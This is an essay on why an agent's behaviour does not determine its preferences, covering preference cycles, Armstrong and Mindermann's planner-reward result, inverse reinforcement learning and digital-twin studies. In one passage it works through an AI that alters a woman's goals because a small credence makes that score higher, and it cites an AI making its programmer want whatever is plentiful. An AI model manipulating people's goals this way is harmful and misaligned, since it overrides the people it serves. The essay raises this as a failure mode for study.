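Nesov argued about preference cycles with cousin_it in the comments under *The utility curve of the human population*, a LessWrong post on how the value of lives adds up. cousin_it described a person's actual preferences as a graph whose points are hypothetical situations and whose arrows are preferences. Some pairs of points have no arrow between them, and some arrows run in circles. Any procedure that turns this graph into a complete ranking must change it somewhere, and different procedures discard different preferences. cousin_it saw no reason to think that any one procedure is the right one.

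A comment under another post, *Inferring utility functions*, gives the example of someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. Removing any one of these preferences breaks the cycle, and the other two then determine a ranking.

| Arrow removed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Vanilla over chocolate | Chocolate, mint, vanilla |
| Chocolate over mint | Mint, vanilla, chocolate |
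| Mint over vanilla | Vanilla, chocolate, mint |

Each flavour comes first in one ranking and last in another. All three repairs keep two of the original preferences and reverse one, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. The commenter also describes Hodge decomposition, which separates the circular part of the arrows from the part that a utility function can represent, and always gives a unique result. Here it rates the three flavours as equal, which avoids an arbitrary choice but gives up all three preferences.

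Knowing how strong the preferences are helps only partly. Suppose a person prefers vanilla to chocolate by 3, chocolate to mint by 2, and mint to vanilla by 1. Removing the weakest preference gives the ranking vanilla, chocolate, mint. Hodge decomposition instead subtracts the average strength, 2, from each preference, which leaves vanilla ahead of both chocolate and mint by 1, and chocolate and mint tied. Both methods put vanilla first, but they rank chocolate and mint differently, and the person's choices don't determine which method to use.

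Larger graphs can have many more repairs. For *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav wrote a program that finds every complete ranking reachable with the fewest added or removed arrows. For one graph with seven options and seven arrows, it found 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings, and an AI could act on only one of them. The average number of repairs was 1.9 for graphs with two options, 9.4 for those with four, and about 40 in a random sample with six, although niplav had thought the number more likely to fall than rise as graphs grew. These averages probably exaggerate the problem for people, whose preferences are much more orderly than random arrows.

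### Given answers and correct answers

Nesov replied that cousin_it was equating preference with choice, which is "prone to whim". In his view, a definition of preference has to compare strategies too large for anyone to comprehend, while an interviewer can only ask yes-or-no questions in English. The interviewer loses precision by simplifying the question, and the person may then answer it wrongly. Nesov called these errors noise, and thought it made no sense to define a signal as the signal plus its noise.

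Nesov distinguished the answer a person gives from the correct answer. Suppose someone choosing ice cream says "mint" because she has confused it with pistachio. When she notices, she withdraws the answer, and she would not want an AI to treat it as her preference just because she said it. Nesov made the same point about himself: if he understands that he has made an error, he does not want his mistaken response counted as correct by definition. He was also interested in correct answers to questions that nobody could physically ask or answer, such as which of two strategies with ten million entries is better. He thought that defining the answers people actually give was trivial if one starts from physics, but that defining the correct ones was a large part of the problem of friendly AI.

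cousin_it answered that whims are all anyone can observe, and that Nesov needed at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise. cousin_it asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading taints with noise. If someone weighs a bag of flour ten times and gets ten slightly different readings, there is a true weight behind them, because the bag has a mass whether or not anyone weighs it. If a share trades at ten different prices in a day, there may be no true price behind them, only the ten prices at which people bought and sold. cousin_it suspected that preferences are like the share. Nesov said that he didn't understand market prices well enough to judge the analogy and that he was not proposing a solution.

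Nesov's point about errors is hard to reject, since everyone sometimes takes back an answer, but it shows only that some answers are wrong, not that every question has a correct one. The ice-cream eater may look at all three of her preferences again and stand by each of them. *Inferring utility functions* describes a neural network that learned to rank items from pairwise choices and recovered the right order even when 10% of the choices were random. The experimenter had chosen the true order before adding the noise, but nobody has a person's true order to compare against. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate preferences from mistakes.

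A cycle may also come from a mixture of consistent rankings, rather than from noise or a real circular preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that such mixtures can produce cycles in the choices of language models. The same could happen with a person. In one mood she ranks vanilla first, then chocolate, then mint, and in another she ranks chocolate first, then mint, then vanilla. If she chooses between vanilla and chocolate in the first mood, and between mint and vanilla in the second, her answers form the cycle above, although she was consistent in both moods. Removing an arrow would be the wrong repair, because a faithful representation of her preferences would contain both rankings and some rule for when each applies.

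### What choices leave out

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticises defining human values by the standard concept of preference, which is a function that takes the state of the agent and of the world and returns a decision between options. The function is a black box, which suits economists because they can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. Sotala argues that too much of what matters is inside the box, including whatever makes values change over time.

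A record of a person's choices leaves out inner conflict. In one psychological test, a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A record of their choices would suggest that they prefer two treats to five. Similarly, a drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but taking it shows only the first desire.

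An input-output map also leaves out experience. Wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala suggests that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, but a choice doesn't show whether the person also likes what they chose.

The black box also gives no way to extend old values to new cases. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. According to Sotala, the law changed because the new rule took very little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. Nobody could have worked that out just from a preference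 for ownership to extend upwards without limit.

Nesov's distinction between given and correct answers deals with some of this. The correct answer for the three-year-old is five treats, whatever the child points to. A complete ranking of strategies also has an entry for aeroplanes, but whoever fills it in has to know why a farmer wanted control of the air above her field. If she wanted to stop a neighbour from building over it, an aircraft at 3,000 metres is no threat to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model needs those reasons and values to predict which new preferences people would endorse. Reasons also help with the problem of size, since a few reasons can generate a very large number of comparisons.

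Experience is harder for Nesov to include. Two programs might compute the same strategy while only one of them suffers, but a ranking of strategies has to rank them equally. His later version, which uses axioms to define utility, could distinguish them, but only if the axioms described the programs' inner workings and specified which of these count as suffering.

### When a choice depends on the menu

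The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of a sensible person whose choices seem to contradict each other. At a dinner table, she politely declines the last apple in the basket, but she would have taken one if there had been two. She prefers taking nothing in the first case and taking an apple in the second, so no single ranking of those two options fits both choices. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something from the offer about the house he would be visiting.

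Bossert and Suzumura keep the ranking in the apple case by adding a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that a norm rules out on that menu. One such pair is a basket holding a single apple and the option of taking it. Once that option is excluded, a person who ranks an apple above nothing will make both of Sen's choices. The case of the man invited to tea requires a finer description of the outcomes. He ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, staying at home second, and tea in a house with cocaine third.

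An input-output map can handle both cases by treating the menu as part of the input. The input is 1 if the basket holds at least two apples and 0 if it holds one, and the output is 1 if the guest takes an apple and 0 if she doesn't. Her polite strategy is "copy", and she can rank it first without contradiction.

But if every difference between menus counts, no choices are inconsistent. Vanilla offered with chocolate and vanilla offered with mint become two different options, and the ice-cream cycle disappears without any repair. To find a cycle, someone has to decide that being the last apple in the basket makes a difference and that being offered next to mint does not. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that whether choices are consistent depends on something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

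## Why behaviour does not determine preference

Single choices can't show a person's aims and norms, and neither can even the largest possible record of her choices, a complete strategy that specifies what she would do after every possible history. An observer who knew this strategy could predict everything she does, but to learn her preference, he would also have to know which of her actions she would stand by and which are mistakes.

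### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person in two parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how good it is for her. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a strategy. The planner contains all her skill and all her failings, such as haste, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If π is her actual strategy, a pair (p, R) fits her if

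p(R) = π.

The observer knows the strategy π but not the reward function R or the planner p that maps R to π, so inferring R is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. For every strategy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, however strange.

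A lost game of chess illustrates these pairs. A woman playing White opens by moving the pawn in front of her king's bishop one square. Black advances the king's pawn. She then moves the pawn in front of her king's knight two squares, and Black's queen checkmates her, the fastest checkmate possible. Although the observer knows what move she would make in every position, at least five pairs fit her behaviour.

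| Planner | Reward function | What happened in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks high reward but overlooks some threats | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | She wanted to win and blundered |
| Perfect | 1 for each move in her strategy, 0 for any other | She wanted to make exactly these moves, and did |
| Ignores the reward function and returns her strategy | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing and moved by reflex |
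| Perverse: picks the move with the lowest reward | −1 for each move in her strategy, 0 for any other | She hated each move and made it for that reason |
| Treats every reward function as the top planner would treat its negative | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | She wanted to lose, planned as if she wanted to win, and blundered |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs *degenerate*. On her second turn she has 19 legal moves. The perfect planner's reward function gives 1 to the knight's pawn move and 0 to the other 18, so the planner chooses that move. The perverse planner chooses the move with the lowest reward, so it makes the same choice when the signs are reversed and the pawn move gets −1 and the others 0. The same holds in every other position.

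Her complete strategy rules out some explanations. She can't be a perfect player who wants to win, because she walked into an avoidable checkmate. If she takes easy wins in other games, she can't be a perfect player who wants to lose either. But more games can't rule out any of the five pairs in the table, because each reproduces her whole strategy.

An AI that acts for her without knowing whether she wants to win or lose has no safe strategy. Suppose it takes over her games and can win or lose at will. If it wins when she wanted to lose, it scores −1 instead of 1, and this shortfall of 2 points is the largest possible. If it tosses a coin each time, it averages 0 and falls short by 1 whatever she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this result. For any strategy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short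 by at least half the largest possible amount.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists often reject contrived theories. Commenters on LessWrong had already considered using simplicity to find goals. One commenter under *Secrets of the eliminati* discussed a game-playing program in which no line of code states the goal, and suggested going through all possible goals, starting with the simplest, to check which would generate the program's play. The commenter did not know how to apply this to humans, and a reply pointed out that people hardly ever play optimally.

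Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not pick out the right pair. They measure the complexity of an object by the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits the chess player. Adding the instruction "apply p to R" to the program for this pair gives a program for her strategy, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + *a*,

where *a* is the length of that instruction. A few more lines turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, one can add "return π whatever the reward function" and a reward function that is always 0. If these lines have length *b*, then

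K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + *a* + *b*.

The numbers *a* and *b* are small and don't depend on how complicated the player is, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour can be. The pair in the bottom row of the table, in which she wants to lose, is also about as simple as the pair in which she wants to win, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few symbols.

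The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a reasonable language to express operations like "apply" and "reverse the sign" briefly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. The perfect planner seems slow at first because it has to consult her strategy once for each of the 19 moves, but a short addition lets it recognise this kind of reward function and consult the strategy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either. One could use the reflex explanation when she plays White and the perfect-planner explanation when she plays Black, which would divide the complexity between the planner and the reward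 function.

The remaining claim is that a pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A reasonable pair has to include the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference and thousands like it. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and in the same person when someone argues with her or changes the order of the questions. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up as well as about the player.

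### Normative assumptions

People do work out what others want. Anyone watching the chess game would say that she wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as a mistake or as a real preference. They call these premises *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what *is* implies what *ought* to be.

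"People who sit down to play chess usually want to win" is a normative assumption. So is "when a player groans and says that she missed the queen, her last move was a mistake". Groaning is something she does, so it is part of her strategy, and it can be explained by pairing the perfect planner with a reward of 1 for groaning at that moment. The groan supports the ordinary explanation only if we already take groans as signs of regret.

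An AI with the wrong assumptions can do harm even if it gives them little weight. Suppose that an AI can either leave a woman alone or change her so that she pursues a new goal. Leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original goal. If the AI changes her, the outcome is worth 9.95 by the original goal and 50 by the new one, which is very easy to satisfy. The AI is 99% sure that the original goal is still the right standard after the change, and gives 1% to the view that her new behaviour shows what she really wants. The expected value of changing her is then

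0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 9.95 ≈ 10.35,

so the AI changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general form of this calculation. It leads to the same result as Yudkowsky's example of the AI that makes its programmer want whatever is plentiful, although this AI is nearly certain of the right answer.

### Could the right pair be the simplest after all?

One critic of the paper accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple but doubted that the reasonable pair is more complex. Every degenerate pair contains her strategy π, so a program for the pair has to generate π. The shortest way to generate it may be to apply her real planner to her real reward function. If so, the program for a degenerate pair is the program for the reasonable pair plus some extra lines, and a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the reasonable pair first. The critic called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.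 If it is true, the complexity of human bias does not count against the reasonable pair, because any program for π has to reproduce her biased behaviour.

The critic also thought that the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could build degenerate pairs of these, such as a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists everything that ever happens. Most people still trust simplicity to find the laws of physics. Armstrong replied that the cases differ because physicists want to predict events, whereas the observer in his paper can already predict everything the person does. He said that splitting her strategy into a planner and a reward function is a separate step. The critic answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which they can't learn from a complete list of events.

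Armstrong's other reply compared the pairs to compressed files. The reasonable pair unpacks into her strategy and a detailed record of her biases, while a degenerate pair unpacks into the strategy and a blank record. The reasonable pair should therefore be the larger file, unless there is a simple way to derive a person's biases from her behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic thought this argument assumed what Armstrong had to show, because under the hypothesis the biases are already part of the shortest description of the strategy.

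Neither side proved its case, and the critic, who didn't believe the hypothesis either, argued only that the paper had not refuted it. Small differences in length could matter a great deal, since a standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, and ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. But changing the programming language can shift lengths by more than ten bits, so such a small lead is weak evidence about anyone's wishes. Armstrong also pointed out that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but slightly less degenerate ones take their place. Excluding all of those more or less amounts to defining the right pair by hand.

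Even if the hypothesis is true, someone still has to decide that the simplest explanation shows what a person wants. Take a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, ineffectively, and only when people are watching. He may care but have several biases that get in the way, or he may want to look as if he cares. The desire to look good is the simpler explanation. An AI that accepted it would help him with his reputation, although on reflection he might want help with his giving.

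### What can be learned if the planner is known

Most researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour, a field called *inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid these problems by assuming a planner. Economists do much the same under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. In one large success it describes, Google researchers used 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that drivers are trying to reach their destinations by routes they like.

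A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that they usually take good actions and sometimes worse ones. The probability that a person in situation *s* takes action *a* is then

exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(*s*, *a*′)/σ),

where Q is the total reward she can expect after the action, σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all her available actions *a*′. Rawat and Rust show that both fields arrive at this formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' model, people always choose the best action, and their choices look random only because observers can't see everything that affects them. In the machine-learning model, the person's objective includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. The two models predict the same choices, so choices alone can't decide between them.

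Suppose that the planner is exactly right. Behaviour still fixes the reward function only up to what researchers call *potential shaping*. One can choose any function Φ of situations and replace the reward function *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)],

where β is the rate at which the person discounts the future and E[Φ(*s*′)] is the average of Φ over the situations that may come next. Behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains however much data one collects.

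For example, a man leaving his office can turn left and walk home through a park, which he values at 3, or turn right and walk home along the high street, which he values at 2. The turns themselves are worth nothing to him. Another reward function gives 10 for turning left and −7 for walking through the park. The totals are still 3 and 2, so both reward functions predict the same walks home. Then builders close the park, and the left turn leads to a lorry route that he values at −1. Under his reward function, turning left is now worth −1 and turning right is still worth 2. Under the other, turning left is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so an AI that had learned that reward function would send him down the lorry route.

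*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous for the three standard planners, which are perfect optimisation and two kinds of noisy rationality. The ambiguity does no harm if the AI uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but it may cause harm in a new one. This is a serious limitation for a friendly AI, because a powerful AI would greatly change people's environment.

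*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of situations and actions, and shows that behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards for anything that has zero probability under the person's strategy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a convention that selects one reward function from each set of equivalent ones. This makes the answer unique, but nothing about the person shows that the selected function is hers. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to each other and aims only for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses as the true one. That would be enough to predict an opponent at chess, but not to know what the opponent would want from an AI.

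The agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's *world model*, its picture of how its actions lead to outcomes, can be only partly identified from its behaviour. The chess player may have made her second pawn move because she wanted to lose, because she overlooked the queen, or because she thought that queens can't move diagonally.

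Observing a person in several environments can narrow down her reward function if the planner is known. But it cannot rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which fit her behaviour in every environment. Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong planner, with a small error in its discount rate or its model of how actions lead to outcomes, can make the inferred reward function very wrong. Suppose a woman takes £100 today over £110 in a year because a pound next year is worth only 90p to her now. An observer who thinks it is worth 95p calculates that the later payment is worth £104.50 to her, and has to invent some other reason why she refused it.

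One way to get a better planner is to learn it from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that trained a model of behaviour on agents whose reward functions were already known. Skalse and Abate report significant practical difficulties in an attempt to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps. To supply known reward functions for people, someone would also have to say what the people in the training data really wanted, which is a normative assumption.

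### The program behind the strategy

An agent's preference may depend on how it works inside as well as on its behaviour. Nesov argued this in the April 2010 thread, after another user remarked that he had not said how to get from an agent's strategy to its preference. He replied that an agent is more than its strategy, because many programs can compute the same one, and he strongly suspected that the way a program computes its behaviour matters to what it prefers. The finished ranking of strategies can leave out these inner workings, but finding the ranking for a particular person may require studying them. Nesov added that we encounter agents as people with brains or software with source code, never as bare strategies, and that working out the complete strategy from either might be hard and pointless.

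The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed length of time. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would be far too large to build, but it could in principle converse as well as a person. Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

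A similar table could hold the chess player's move for every position. It would lose the same game in the same way, but nothing in it compares winning with losing or looks ahead to the queen. If she wanted to win and the table wants nothing, then two agents with the same strategy can differ in what they want, so strategy doesn't determine preference. On Daniel Dennett's view, however, it makes sense to ascribe wants to anything whose behaviour they help to predict, and "it is trying to win" predicts the table's moves as well as hers. But then no fact about her favours the first row of the table of pairs over the others, and the only reason to choose it is convenience.

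Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent seems to help identify its preference. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. Now suppose that Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is *above* a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which version wants the money.

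The reader relies on the names of the variables, such as the one for the probability of winning. A brain has no such labels, so someone has to establish what its signals stand for. The two versions would also behave differently if Bob looked nervous. A harder case is a pair of programs that always act alike. One picks the action with the highest value of some quantity, while the other stores the same quantity with its sign reversed and picks the action with the lowest value. Their code differs only in the sign. It is again a matter of interpretation whether the stored quantity measures how much the program likes an outcome or how much it dislikes it.

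### Reading preferences from mental models

Armstrong later proposed a normative assumption to guide the search inside the brain. People often imagine different versions of a situation and judge one better than another. Armstrong called such a mental model, together with the judgement, a *partial preference*, and proposed that a person's real preferences are built from these. For example, the chess player imagines a game in which she saw the queen coming and judges it better than the one she played. Neither the reflex explanation nor the perverse one includes such a judgement, so finding it in her brain would count against both.

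In the formal version, a mental model M has properties that can take different values, such as "White saw the threat: yes or no". A separate function maps each description in the model to the set of possible worlds it describes. A judgement J compares two descriptions *x* and *y*. The sign of J(*x*, *y*) shows which one the person prefers, and the size of J(*x*, *y*) shows how strongly. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so J(*y*, *x*) = −J(*x*, *y*). J is defined only for the comparisons she actually makes.

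At any moment a person is using one such model or none. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, though she could answer a question about it at once. Armstrong therefore considered *hypotheticals*, short events that would make her use some model and pass judgement, such as a question from a friend, an email, or something on television in the background. If H is the set of all hypotheticals that could happen to her in a given week, there is a map

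H → {pairs (M, J)}

from each event to the model and the judgement that it would call up. Each event has to be short and the first of its kind that week, so that it reveals her views without reshaping them. Nobody could run all these events, and an AI would only estimate the map.

Some hypotheticals raise questions the person has never considered, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong called these *one-step hypotheticals*. Each one concerns what she would think on first meeting the problem, not after becoming wiser, so it extends her current views only a little.

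A reader objected that such mental models may not exist until someone asks. Before anyone offers him tea or coffee, he said, he has no model of the choice and no preference. When asked, he makes up a model, perhaps of a large coffee and a small tea, and its details depend on how the question was put. If so, Armstrong has only moved the difficulty from values to mental models. Another reader suspected that people would answer the Neanderthal question at random and then defend their answer to stay consistent.

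Armstrong replied that later rationalisation doesn't matter, because the AI never asks the questions. He expected the answers to contradict each other, more often for new questions than for familiar ones, but not to be random. Someone choosing between tea and coffee already has tastes that affect the choice, and the way her answers change with the wording is itself information. This reply is fair if her answers follow some pattern, but the AI must still decide what to do when one wording makes her favour the Neanderthals' rights and another makes her oppose them. Armstrong intended to use her preferences about her own preferences to settle such cases, but those can conflict as well.

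Another critic asked how an AI could tell which models in a brain express the person's own preferences. A good chess player imagines what her opponent wants, so her brain contains a model in which the checkmate of her own king is labelled "good". An AI that counted every labelled model would conclude that she partly wanted to lose. To exclude the model of her opponent, the AI needs a theory of which labels express her own preferences. The critic also doubted that neuroscience could find such models in a brain within ten years, but thought the proposal was the most promising approach to learning human values at the time.

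### An agent whose parts are known

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai removed the scientific difficulty by inventing a simple agent whose mind has two parts and specifying exactly how they work. The *master* stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind. It wants health, sex, status and power, but can't act. The *slave* stands for the conscious part, and controls everything the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and any other goals the master gives it. The master steers the slave with pleasure and pain, and by rewriting its goals without its knowledge.

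For example, the master may make the slave obsessed with number theory, because a mathematician can gain status. The slave then honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake. Years later circumstances change, and the slave suddenly finds mathematics a waste of time and wants to go into politics. It sincerely wants power to help others. Once the slave has power, the master no longer needs the altruism and deletes it.

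This agent's program is known, as are the goals of both parts and how they affect each other, so nobody has to infer anything about it. Wei Dai then asked whose preferences an AI should extract, and gave three possible answers.

An AI could treat the agent as a single individual, in which case the master's goals would be the real ones and the love of mathematics only a means to status. Or it could extract only the slave's preferences, since the slave is the conscious part and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The result would then depend on when the AI examined the agent, because the slave's goals were different before and after the change of career. This element of chance seemed wrong to Wei Dai. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that people often fall in love by chance and want the person no less for it.

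Or the AI could look for a compromise between the two parts. Wei Dai wasn't sure he understood the reasoning behind this. One commenter suggested that the slave could hold goals closer to the master's, so that the master would rewrite them less often. But the gap between their goals is useful, because people are more willing to trust someone who honestly believes in her own altruism.

Critics also attacked the model itself. Some thought that the "master" was evolution, which has no mind and no claim on anyone's help. Others objected that neither half of a human mind is an agent in its own right. These are good reasons to doubt that people resemble the model. But the model was meant to test methods of extracting preference, and a method that works on people should also give an answer for a simpler agent.

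In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested a general method of comparing a physical object with every possible implementation of every possible utility function to see which of them matches. Nesov objected that a human will not match any well-designed AI. Wei Dai replied that he meant to include flawed implementations, but conceded that two different utility functions could then match the same object, so the method would also need a theory of which implementation is more flawed. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalised this difficulty as a theorem.

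Wei Dai also asked whether the slave would have any duty to respect what the master wants if the slave got the chance to take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI with goals the slave chose. People who write down a definition of human preference would be in much the same position, since the conscious part of the mind would do the writing. A commenter replied that it is hard to have reliable opinions about a complete redesign of the human mind.

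## How well a learned map predicts a person's choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the chess player would do in every position. Nobody has such a complete strategy for a real person, but researchers now use language models to approximate parts of one. They give a model information about someone, ask it to answer new questions as she would, and compare its answers with hers. Many call such a model her *digital twin*.

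### Survey answers after a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun their simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

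The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. For each question, the model received information about the participant, but not her answer to that question, and picked one of the listed options. Its score is the share of questions where it chose the same option she had. The last column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

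| Basis of the prediction | Matches | Share of 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and surveys, with training on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

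Predictions from demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, while the interview and surveys together added 13.5 points. Some of that gain came from looking up answers. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

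People's accounts of themselves helped to predict their survey answers, but not their choices in economic games played for money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21.

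### The retest ceiling

If people change a fifth of their answers within two weeks, it seems unfair to expect a model to match all of them. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the same questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the model matches the person's answers as well as they do when they answer again two weeks later.

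Suppose that a woman answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, and that a model matches 68 of her first answers. Its normalised score is

68 / 80 = 85%.

The model got between 60% and 85% of her settled opinions right, depending on how many of its 68 matches were among the 20 answers she later changed. If none were, it matched 68 of the 80 answers she kept, or 85%. If it matched all 20, it matched only 48 of the 80, or 60%.

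The normalised score also doesn't show how well a model could do without knowing anything about her. If guessing the most common answer to each question matches hers 60 times, that guess scores 75%. The model's 68 matches then cover 8 of the 20 points between this baseline and her own consistency of 80, or 40%. By the same calculation, the simulations based on interviews and surveys covered about two thirds of the gap.

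This kind of score can also exceed 100%, so a person's consistency is not a true ceiling for it. Suppose she answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Two of her answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. Its normalised score is about 110%, because the earlier answer used to predict her later one also varies at random.

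Two weeks is short enough that most changed answers are probably noise, not changes of mind. Over longer periods, people's moral judgements also change, which is a separate problem for a fixed definition.

### Telling people apart

A model can be right about people on average and still be almost useless for predicting any one of them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that one could shuffle the digital twins' answers among the participants without changing the average or the spread. In their tests, the twins often reproduced the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

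Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, built digital twins of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They tested the twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, and 1,784 of the people took part in the same studies. The accuracy score depends on the distance between a person's answer and her twin's. If she answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

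The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only a person's demographics, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts. They did help the twins rank people relative to one another. Across participants, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

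Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ in correlation, because accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's answers, while correlation measures how well they track the differences between people. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic models might predict 3 for both, and full twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. The twins' correlation has some practical value. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, an earlier version of the work, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) estimated that a conventional statistical model would need about 180 people's answers to a question to match it.

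*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins with a simpler method that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging everyone else's answers. The average did better in all four datasets. In one of them, it reached 92.6% of the participants' retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. A predictor can therefore score above 90% on the normalised scale without using any facts about the person.

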